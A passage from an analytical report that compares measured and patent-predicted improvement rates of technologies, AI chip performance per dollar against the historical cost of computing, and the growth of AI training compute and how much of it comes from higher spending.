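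The 36.5% is almost the same as the measured rate for processors, 0.363, while 42% is close to the rates predicted from patents, which are 42.6% for semiconductor devices in the preprint and 0.436 for processors in Triulzi and Magee's data. So the change probably replaced a measured rate with a predicted one. This makes the comparison with other predictions fairer, but 0.363 is still the right figure for comparing chips with a measured AI rate.

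### How accurate the predictions are

Centrality explains 63% of the variation in the logarithm of k across the thirty domains. That is a lot for a measure that contains no performance data, but its predictions for individual technologies still have large errors. The residuals in the patent application imply that a prediction is typically off by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction.

| Domain | Measured k | k predicted from patents |
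|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre | 0.651 | 0.375 |
| Wireless communication | 0.504 | 0.425 |
| Memory chips | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| Processors | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Solar power | 0.095 | 0.161 |
| Wind turbines | 0.092 | 0.066 |
| Permanent magnets | 0.048 | 0.179 |
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 |

Nine of the thirty predictions in Triulzi and Magee's full table are wrong by more than a factor of two, even though these are the domains used to fit the line. Errors for new domains should, if anything, be larger.

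The miss on genome sequencing is especially relevant to AI because it shows that predictions from patents can overlook an exceptional technology. Sequencing has a k of 0.84 in Farmer and Lafond's cost data, but a prediction from its patents would have been slightly below the median rate of the thirty measured domains.

The method did better on solar and wind power. Their measured rates were almost equal up to about 2010, but the rate predicted from patents was much higher for solar, and Farmer and Lafond's cost series also show solar improving faster. TechNext, a company that Singh, Triulzi and Magee founded to develop the method, reports that a model of solar and wind as of 2000 correctly projected, about two decades in advance, that solar would become cheaper than onshore wind. The company has an interest in selecting its successes, so this example doesn't show how often the method is right.

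A change in how companies patent can also make a prediction inaccurate. Barry and colleagues applied two patent-based formulas to hybrid corn and got a rate consistent with field trials, 0.015, only when they used patents filed before 2008. Companies' patenting practices changed that year, but there is no evidence that corn began to improve at a different rate.

Software raises a more serious problem, because none of the thirty domains is software. The nearest is electronic computation, which has the highest centrality of the thirty, at 0.763, followed by optical fibre at 0.643. With the correction, these values correspond to predicted rates of about 1.0 and 0.46. Electronic computation is therefore the only domain that can be used to check predictions above 0.46, and its predicted rate is three times its actual rate. None of the thirty can be used to check predictions above 1.0. At least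 26 of the 1,757 domains have predicted rates above 1.0, including all of the top twenty.

Small changes in the method also have large effects on the highest predicted rates. When the researchers replaced the centrality of a domain's own patents with that of the patents they cite, the fit to the thirty domains was almost identical and the average prediction changed by about one percentage point. But the highest rate rose from 230% to 262%, and one domain's rate changed by 122 percentage points.

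The broad finding that software improves quickly is more reliable than the individual rates. Dividing the top twenty predicted rates by three, to match the error for electronic computation, still leaves all of them above the measured rate for processors. Their order and exact values deserve little confidence. *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), a commentary on the economics blog Supply Side Liberal, recommends taking the predictions "with a grain of salt" and proposes the good test of choosing domains at random and measuring how fast they actually improve.

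### Applying the method to AI patents

The preprint's lists of the largest and fastest domains do not include AI as a separate domain. Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) estimated rates for AI subdomains in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, using patents up to September 2020. They argue that AI needs an indirect measure because no single metric combines accuracy, speed, energy use and ease of interpretation.

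To identify AI patents, the researchers first searched broadly by class and keyword, but this returned many highly central patents that had little to do with AI. They switched to stricter criteria from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and looked for keywords only in abstracts and claims, since many patents mention AI in the background section without using it. This left 19,978 patents, which they divided into techniques, such as logic programming, and applications, such as computer vision.

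| Application | Predicted k | Technique | Predicted k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language generation | 1.96 | Rule-based machine learning | 0.92 |
| Predictive analytics | 1.38 | Multi-task learning | 0.86 |
| Dialogue | 1.20 | Cognitive modeling | 0.73 |
| Distributed AI | 0.92 | Logic programming | 0.73 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 0.66 | Meta-learning | 0.69 |
| Robotics | 0.59 | Semi-supervised learning | 0.65 |
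| Computer vision | 0.47 | Neural networks and deep learning | below average |

Natural language generation has a k of 1.96, which means it improves sevenfold every year, about as fast as the fourth-fastest of the 1,757 domains. Computer vision, with a k of 0.47, improves by a factor of 1.6 a year. Brain-computer interfaces have the lowest k of the applications, at 0.10. Rezazadegan and colleagues attribute the slower rates of robots and vehicles to their physical parts, which interact with one another and are expensive to develop.

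The computer vision figure is close to the 42.1% that Singh and colleagues give for digital watermarking and image analysis, but the two studies use the same method and much of the same data, so this is only a check on consistency. The predicted rate also depends heavily on which patents are selected. For example, Singh and colleagues' rate for robotics in general, which Supply Side Liberal quotes from a newspaper column, is 18.5%, less than a third of the 0.59 for robotics within AI.

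Experts also disagree about which patents belong to AI. Rezazadegan and colleagues report that more than 87% of their patents also appear in the US patent office's AI dataset, but this doesn't show how many AI patents their narrow search missed. The patent office's dataset also has problems. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) compares it with an alternative classification, using the patents included in both as a benchmark. Patents included only in the alternative cite the benchmark patents much more than those included only in the patent office's dataset do. Because an increase of 0.1 in average centrality nearly doubles k, differences in selection could easily change the predicted rate for AI.

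Rezazadegan and colleagues rank AI as a whole second to optical telecommunication among the thirty measured domains, so its k is between 0.504, the rate for wireless communication, and 0.651, the rate for optical telecommunication. But they compare a predicted rate for AI with measured rates for the other domains. If all the rates were predicted, electronic computation would rank first at 1.02, and AI would rank second or third, depending on whether it exceeds the 0.516 predicted for 3D printing. Optical fibre would rank below AI.

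By this estimate, AI is in the upper tail but isn't an outlier, since dozens of software domains have higher predicted rates. Its place in the upper tail is uncertain, because if the formula overestimates AI as much as it overestimates electronic computation, AI's true k would be about 0.16 to 0.21, not far above the median of the measured domains.

Patents might also underestimate AI's rate of improvement. They take years to process, so they lag behind a fast-moving field. Inventors never patented backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, and companies have released major tools and models openly instead of patenting them. US and European rules also restrict patents on abstract ideas. Rezazadegan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that their results apply mainly to industrial AI. They add that many AI patents apply AI to some other technology, so a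 patent's centrality may come from that technology rather than from AI.

### What the deep learning result says about the method

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers and underlies today's language models. Yet its predicted rate of improvement was below the average for AI techniques and well below the rate for rule-based machine learning, which searches data for local rules. Rezazadegan and colleagues treat the low rate as a finding about deep learning rather than a sign of a flaw in the prediction method. They argue that progress in deep learning depends on unsustainable growth in computing power. They cite an estimate that the computation needed rises with the ninth power of performance, so doubling performance would take about 500 times as much computation.

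The patent study puts deep learning's k below the 0.65 of semi-supervised learning, but measurements of deep learning itself give higher values. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a k of 1.04. In a work in progress, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues try to remove the effects of cheaper hardware and market competition, and estimate that the efficiency of running AI models rises 3- to 10-fold a year, a k of 1.10 to 2.30.

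The low prediction could still be right, because the estimate by Ho and colleagues is imprecise. Their 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, and 22 months would mean a k of only 0.38. Computational efficiency is also just one aspect of performance, so the overall rate could be slower. It is harder to defend the prediction by attributing deep learning's progress to spending on computers rather than to improvement in the technique, because Ho and colleagues measure the computation needed for a fixed result, which larger budgets alone would not reduce.

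Rezazadegan and colleagues also defend their low rate for deep learning by saying that it concerns deep learning as a theoretical technique, while its practical successes appear under applications such as language and vision. This is hard to reconcile with the rate of 1.96 for natural language generation, since recent advances in text generation came from deep learning. If those advances appear in patents under the application rather than the technique, a technique's predicted rate is a poor guide to how fast it is improving.

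Averaging may be part of the explanation. Deep learning has far more patents than rule-based learning, but a smaller share of them are highly central. A popular technique could attract thousands of routine patents that lower its average, even if its best inventions advance quickly. The patents also go back decades, so the average combines recent deep learning with much older neural networks.

The study has no performance data to check its rates against. To support the high rate for text generation, Rezazadegan and colleagues cite a recent surge of activity in generative AI, although they argue elsewhere that activity is not the same as progress. Deep learning is one of the few areas where independent measurements can be used to check the patent-based ranking, and the ranking looks wrong there. For AI, measured rates should therefore take precedence over patent-based ones wherever they exist.

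## AI chips: performance per dollar against the long record of computing

Chip performance per dollar is the AI measure most like the entries in the older datasets, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, it has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, which is a doubling every 1.7 years, or a k of 0.40. Economists have tracked the cost of computing for far longer than AI chips have existed, so we have a good record to compare this rate with.

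### How Epoch AI calculates the figure

Epoch AI's figure is a spending-weighted average in constant dollars and covers 24 chips from six companies over the 12 quarters of 2023 through 2025. Its 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a k between 0.31 and 0.51.

AI chips' performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, but the average dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more performance than in 2024. The jump came as Nvidia's Blackwell chips went from none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% at the end of 2025.

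The choice of method matters because the data cover so few quarters. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 between the first quarter and the last. Using only those endpoints, the method that follows from Farmer and Lafond's model, gives a k of 0.33. Fitting only record-setting chips, as the MIT group does, would show no progress after the third quarter of 2024, when Google's TPU v6e chip first appears in the data, because no chip had beaten its performance per dollar by the end of 2025. But the comparison unfairly favors the TPU. Google built it mainly for its own use, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the prices of Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's large profit margin.

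A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which gives a k of 0.40 over nine years.

### The cost of computing since 1945

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) traces the cost of computation from clerks with pencils to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus set the speed of a person doing arithmetic by hand at one, then linked addition times, instruction rates and modern benchmark tests to rate 253 machines and methods on one scale. Linking measures this way could easily compound errors, so he had a colleague time a personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was about 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion on his index.

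Costs barely fell before the mid-1940s (k was about 0.01) and have fallen quickly ever since. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) continued the record to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), which are general-purpose processors, and graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. The paper's percentages are easy to misread because they come from base-10 logarithms, so they have to be multiplied by 2.303 to get k. For example, the 19.5% a year it gives for CPUs in 2000–2005 is a k of 0.45.

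| Period | Hardware | k | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Whole computers | 0.45 | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | Whole computers | 0.43 | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | Whole computers | 0.36 | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | Whole computers | 0.22 | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | Whole computers | 0.74 | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | Whole computers | 0.61 | Nordhaus |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs | 0.45 | Coyle and Hampton |
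| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 0.21 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 0.03 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs, 32-bit | 0.33 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs, 32-bit | 0.19 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 0.40 | Epoch AI |

Nordhaus could not explain the slow decade after 1975, but the slowdown after 2005 has a better-known cause. Until about 2004, engineers could fit more transistors on a chip without increasing its power use, but then heat became a limit and clock speeds stalled. Chip makers added more cores instead, which helps only with work that can be split into parallel parts. The 0.03 for CPUs after 2015 is an average of four benchmarks. On the two that measure how many tasks a machine completes in a given time, k was still about 0.10 to 0.12. On one that measures how fast it completes a single task, the cost of computing rose, perhaps partly because of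 chip shortages during the pandemic.

People who follow AI noticed the slowdown at the time. Grace (2017) found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years (k = 0.58), but that the same drop was by then taking about twelve years (k = 0.19). She described the price data as a mess of conflicting numbers.

The table may overstate the rates for its fastest decades. For 1990–2002, Nordhaus's own series gives a k of 0.58, while two studies of personal computers that he cites, covering most of the same decade, give 0.37 and 0.38. He suggests that such studies find slower declines partly because they price the whole machine, including parts like disk drives that have little to do with computation. AI chips are improving about as fast as personal computers did in the 1990s if the lower figures are the better guide, but clearly more slowly if Nordhaus's figure is.

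Earlier estimates for GPUs were mostly lower than 0.40. In 2022, Epoch AI analyzed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found a k of 0.28 for performance per dollar. The 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning had a k of 0.33, but Epoch AI suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories choosing better GPUs rather than from faster progress in the hardware. The same doubt applies to the current figure, which also depends on what people buy. k was 0.23 for the GPUs with the best performance per dollar in each month, which are the closest equivalent to the MIT group's record-setters.

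### The effect of number formats

Computers store numbers as strings of bits, and shorter strings are less precise but faster to process. For decades, 32 bits was the usual length for graphics and most consumer software, while scientific computing often used 64. Neural networks turned out to tolerate much less precision, so chip designers added support for 16-bit, 8-bit and, most recently, 4-bit numbers. They also added tensor cores, circuits specialized for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks. Epoch AI finds that chips are on average about 11 times faster with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, and 13 times faster with 8-bit integers, than with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the new formats and tensor cores account for about half of the overall performance gain since the formats were introduced.

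NVIDIA's 2023 conference keynote, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, breaks down a thousandfold gain over ten years in how fast a single chip can run AI models.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Contribution to k |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 0.28 |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| Skipping zeros in the data (sparsity) | 2 | 0.07 |
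| Total | 1,000 | 0.69 |

These gains in speed overstate the gains in speed per dollar, because the chips also became more expensive. Smaller transistors, which people usually credit for progress in chips, account for only about an eighth of the total speedup. The largest share comes from calculating with shorter numbers. That source will run out, because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit.

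Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) object to "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. In one version of the law, AI chips improve a thousandfold in eight years, a k of 0.87. This version compares 16-bit operations on a chip from 2016 with 4-bit operations on one from 2024, and assumes that the newer chip can skip half the numbers. Removing a factor of four for the shorter numbers and two for the skipping leaves a k of about 0.61, which still doesn't account for price.

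Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. How fast these GPUs improved per dollar depends heavily on which feature one measures.

| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | k |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations, with sparsity | 49.7% | 0.40 |
| 16-bit operations | 40.8% | 0.34 |
| 32-bit operations, with sparsity | 39.6% | 0.33 |
| 32-bit operations | 31.3% | 0.27 |
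| Memory capacity | 9.0% | 0.09 |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 0.08 |

These rates are in current dollars, so adjusting for inflation would raise them slightly. Even the 16-bit rate includes some gain from shorter numbers, because GPUs before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware and the rate uses 32-bit speeds for those chips.

Epoch AI's comparable estimate for 16-bit operations is lower, at 30% a year, or a k of 0.26. Epoch includes many less common chips and fits separate trends for tensor cores and ordinary circuits, so the jump in speed when tensor cores arrived doesn't count as progress in either trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine both kinds of circuit because they compete for space on the same chip. Their approach seems better for measuring what an AI developer gets for a dollar, since the developer will use whichever circuit is faster.

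At least part of the drop in the GPU rate in the 2010s, from 0.33 to 0.19, probably comes from measuring the wrong feature for AI. Coyle and Hampton measured GPUs by their ordinary 32-bit speed, relying on an earlier finding that the trend was similar for 16-bit numbers. But after 2016, designers put much of their effort into tensor cores and shorter number formats, and 32-bit speed doesn't capture those improvements.

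Epoch AI's current figure avoids most of this problem by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that processes numbers half as long at twice the speed gets the same score. But the correction is incomplete for the newest chips. Nvidia's B300 performs 3.1 times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so its score is more than 50% higher when calculated from its 4-bit speed than from its 8-bit speed.

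Epoch AI rates the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, so it appears to use the chip's 4-bit speed. Based on published speeds, the closely related B300 is about 184 times as powerful as the P100 at 4 bits but only 118 times at 8 bits. By the end of 2025, GB300s accounted for 53% of spending on AI chips. Scoring them at 8 bits would lower k between the first and last quarters from 0.33 to about 0.26.

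Shorter number formats are real progress for a company running a language model that performs just as well at 8 bits. They don't help a climate scientist who needs 64-bit arithmetic, and the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has fallen since the H100 of 2022.

### Prices, achieved speeds and whole systems

Chip prices are uncertain because large customers negotiate privately, and Nvidia usually publishes no official price for its top products. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to exclude about a third of their GPUs from the performance-per-dollar calculations. Epoch AI estimates one typical price per chip from reported sales, executives' statements and order values, so its estimates miss most later discounts.

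Rental prices are an alternative. For chips that companies could only rent, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) used Google's cloud prices and assumed that 40% of the price was profit. If the true margin were constant, an error in this assumption would not affect k, but margins change over time. Coyle and Hampton found that the price of cloud computing in the UK, adjusted for performance, fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market. Greater competition between providers can therefore lower rental prices and make hardware seem to improve faster than it does.

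All the AI chip rates above use the peak speeds that manufacturers advertise, but training a model typically achieves only 20 to 70% of the peak. This affects k only if the achieved share changes over time. If it fell from 40% to 30% over three years, for example, k would be about 0.10 lower than the rate calculated from peak speeds. The share is likely to fall for some work, because chips can't calculate faster than memory supplies them with data, and memory bandwidth per dollar has a k of only 0.08. The older CPU and computer series rely largely on benchmark tests, so they capture more of these limits than the AI figures do.

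Epoch AI also counts only the price of the chip and its card, leaving out the rest of the server, the network and the electricity. Nordhaus priced whole computers and included operating costs where he could. Adding the other equipment would lower the rate for AI if that equipment improves more slowly than the chips. In Nordhaus's own example, computation falls from all of a computer's cost in 1965 to a quarter in 2005, and leaving out everything else raises k only from 0.45 to 0.48, which suggests that the effect is modest. Including electricity is less likely to lower the rate, because the 16-bit performance per watt of Nvidia's top GPUs has a k of 0.44, higher than the k for performance per dollar.

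### Whether AI chips are unusually fast

AI chips are improving about as fast as computing hardware usually has since the Second World War. Joining Nordhaus's rates up to 2006 to Coyle and Hampton's CPU rates from 2006 to 2022 gives an average k of 0.40 over 77 years, the same as Epoch AI's figure for AI chips. The data don't justify so close a match, because Nordhaus's series covers whole computers and Coyle and Hampton's covers only processors. Still, the confidence interval for AI chips, 0.31 to 0.51, includes the rates for all three decades from 1945 to 1975 and lies entirely below Nordhaus's rates for 1985 to 2006.

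When measured in a fixed number format, AI chips appear to improve more slowly, with a k of roughly 0.26 to 0.34, somewhat below the postwar average. Their improvement is fast mainly compared with that of recent CPUs, whose k was 0.21 between 2005 and 2015 and close to zero afterwards.

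## Training compute: how much of its growth is spending

Training compute probably has the most quoted growth rate in AI. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. This gives a k of 1.61, with an interval of 1.39 to 1.79. DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in either family of measured rates, has a k of 0.84. But most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, so it may not belong in a ranking of technologies.

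### How researchers estimate training compute

Many developers keep the size of their training runs secret, so researchers estimate it from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, to show how the formula works. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. The chips would have performed 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they had run at peak speed throughout. Epoch AI puts the actual total at 3.8 × 10²⁵, so they averaged 38% of their peak. Analysts have to guess this share when a developer discloses less. For Llama 3.1 405B, any guess between 30%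 and 50% would have given a total within a third of Epoch AI's figure.

The number of chips can be harder to guess. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discussed xAI's model Grok 3. Edelman thought xAI had trained it on about 80,000 chips, in a cluster that held between 100,000 and 200,000. On that estimate, assuming that xAI used the whole cluster would overstate the compute by a factor of up to 2.5. Such errors matter less for the growth rate than for any one model's compute. If k is calculated from two models five years apart, doubling the compute estimate for one of them changes k by 0.14.

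The data are also getting old. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little information on closed models released since early 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The rate depends on which models and years the fit includes.

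| Models | Period | Annual factor (90% interval) | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) | 1.41 |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) | 1.67 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 1.44 |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 (2.8–4.1) | 1.19 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 (7.4–12.2) | 2.25 |
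| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) | 1.61 |

The AlphaGo systems, which play the board game Go, used huge amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Language models have a high rate, 9.5×, because they started small and caught up with the largest systems of other kinds around 2020. Since then they have grown at about the same rate as the rest of the frontier, so 5× is a better guide than 9.5× to the growth of the largest runs.

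### How much of the growth is spending

Epoch AI currently estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. At that rate, spending accounts for 78% of training compute's k of 1.61, and the rest comes from computation per dollar, which grows about 1.4× a year.

Other estimates of cost growth are lower. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that costs have grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×, based on 41 models that were among the ten largest at release. If compute grew 4.2× a year over roughly the same period, spending accounts for 61% of the growth and computation per dollar has a k of 0.56, well above the usual rate for chips. Much of the difference comes from Google, which trains on its own, cheaper TPUs. Without the TPU models, costs grew 3.0× a year, which again leaves growth of 1.4× a year in computation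 per dollar.

Comparing the largest runs at each end of the period gives a similar result. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-3 and for Grok 4, with costs in 2023 dollars.

| | GPT-3, May 2020 | Grok 4, July 2025 | Increase | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,600× | 1.44 |
| Cost | $2 million | $500 million | 250× | 1.08 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6.5× | 0.36 |

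Spending accounts for three quarters of the growth in training compute in this comparison. The figures are rough, and rounding GPT-3's cost to the nearest million dollars could alone move the last k by about 0.05 either way. The choice of final model matters more. If the comparison ended with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, k for computation per dollar would be 0.67, largely because of the cheap TPUs.

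These costs cover the value that the hardware loses during each training run, plus electricity, because developers can use the hardware again. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost $40 million. They assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve, at a k of 0.32, or a loss of 28% a year.

This assumption accounts for part of the measured rise in computation per dollar. If two developers train on the same type of chip a year apart, the later run costs 28% less under the formula, so computation per dollar appears to rise even though the chip hasn't improved. Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental rates, which don't depend on the assumption, and found almost the same growth in cost, 2.5× a year. The broad split between spending and hardware therefore seems sound, but the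 0.36 isn't fully independent evidence of how fast chips improve.

The costs also cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues studied four models in detail and found that pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29 to 49% of the full development cost. They assume that experiments and failed attempts bring a model's total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run.

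### Chips, speed and running time

Training compute can also be broken down into physical quantities: the number of chips, their speed, and how long they run. Epoch AI measured the growth of each since 2018 among the ten largest models.

| Source of growth | Annual factor (10th to 90th percentile) | k | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 (1.50–1.91) | 0.52 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 (1.37–1.71) | 0.43 | 33% |
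| Speed of each chip | 1.41 (1.36–1.48) | 0.34 | 27% |

The product of the three factors grows 3.6× a year, somewhat less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI finds by measuring compute directly. The gap arises because different models lack data on different factors. Among models with data on all three, the product grows 4.3× a year. Chips may also be running closer to their peak speed. Epoch AI found that the share of peak speed achieved grew 1.1× a year, but it had data for only 22 models and left this factor out. For language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown a little more slowly, by 1.4× a year.

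These factors divide up the same growth as spending and computation per dollar do, so adding the two breakdowns would count everything twice. Suppose a developer replaces its chips with the same number of new ones that are twice as fast and cost 1.4 times as much, and trains for the same time. This is a doubling of chip speed in the physical breakdown, and a 1.4-fold rise in both spending and computation per dollar in the financial one, which multiply to about 2. Using more chips and running them for longer both count mainly as spending, because every extra hour on a chip costs money.

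The factor of 1.4 appears in both breakdowns and in the growth of run length, but it measures something different each time. Computation per dollar and speed per chip would grow at the same rate only if chip prices stayed constant.

### Whether training compute belongs in the ranking

The main argument for leaving training compute out of the ranking is that it mostly measures how much computing developers buy. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller share to better hardware.

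Budgets also limit spending in a way that they don't limit technical performance. If the cost of the largest run kept growing 3.5× a year from Grok 4's $500 million, a single run would cost as much as the current annual output of the United States by about 2034. Large companies are already stretching their finances to build data centers. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year.

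Training compute is a total, so it is fairer to compare it with other totals. Epoch AI compared its growth of about 4× a year with the peak growth rates of mobile phone adoption (2×), solar installation (1.5×) and human genome sequencing (3.3×). The solar figure is equivalent to a k of 0.41, about four times the k for solar panel prices, so technologies can spread much faster than they improve.

Training compute matters because it drives what AI can do. Epoch AI estimates that greater scale accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in language models' performance over the decade to 2024. Its *AI in 2030* argues that better algorithms also matter mainly because they let developers use more compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) ties the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete to the growth of compute, since both grew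 at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. That result depends on a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and two exponential trends over the same six years can't by themselves show that one caused the other.

Training compute is an input, even if it drives capability. A ranking of technologies should be based on performance, or on performance per unit of input.

Another argument for including training compute is that older technologies also improved by getting bigger. Some of the MIT metrics, such as those for aircraft and power lines, increase with size. Making many chips work on one problem is also an engineering achievement. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes machines that have more than 100,000 AI chips and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city.

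A larger aircraft can carry each passenger more cheaply, but a developer that doubles its order for chips gets about twice the computation for about twice the money. Any saving from larger clusters would show up in computation per dollar, which the ranking can include.

The better choice is to report the 1.61 outside the ranking. Computation per dollar qualifies for the ranking, but its k of 0.36 mostly reflects the same hardware progress as the 0.40 for AI chips, so including both would count one improvement twice.

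### Signs of slower growth

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI measures this by comparing each chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of an H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

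Most of the growth in chip sales also comes from higher spending. Dividing the yearly growth factor of 2.5 for sales by the 1.49 for chip performance per dollar leaves spending growth of about 70% a year. Epoch AI finds that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been rising at the same rate.

Training runs have been able to grow faster than chip sales partly because each run uses only a small share of the world's chips. *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, estimated that share at about 2.5% for a frontier run. If training compute grew 5× a year while the supply of computing power grew 2.5×, and run lengths stopped growing, the share would double every year and reach 100% in a little over five years.

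Run lengths probably will stop growing soon, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a model has to be ready by a certain date, and the developer is choosing how many years, L, to train it. If chips and algorithms together improve at rate k, and the run can use only what exists when it starts, the result is proportional to

L·exp(−kL)

Training for longer raises the first term but requires an earlier start, which lowers the second. The product is highest when L = 1/k. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, which gives a combined k of 1.40 and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

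Edelman expects developers to stop well short of that limit, at three to six months, because they also need time to turn a trained model into a product. She thought in 2025 that growth had probably already fallen below 5× a year and would be 2.5× to 3× without longer runs.

Growth in the leading companies' total computing power has not yet slowed that much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page put the growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. These figures include computing for experiments and for serving customers, so they don't show how fast the largest training runs are growing. Epoch AI says the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which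 is equivalent to growing 3.3× a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic can outpace the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Together they had an estimated 15 to 20% of operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their capacity each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry's capital spending more than doubled each year, starting from Epoch AI's estimate of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

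## Algorithmic efficiency in AI and in older algorithms

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. A model's performance also depends on the training methods and the data, and developers have improved both. Researchers measure this improvement as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a result that once took 100 units of compute now takes 25, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Unlike training compute, algorithmic efficiency can go into the ranking because it measures performance per unit of input.

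Estimates of how fast AI's algorithmic efficiency improves range from less than 1.6× to about 60× a year. The two main families of technology data include no software, but computer scientists have studied the rates of improvement of older algorithms, such as those for searching databases or planning production. These older algorithms are the closest comparison for AI's training methods.

### Two ways to measure efficiency

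The simpler method is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute that any model needs to reach it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. According to Ho and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 in the seven years from 2012 to 2019, so k was 0.54, or 1.7× a year.

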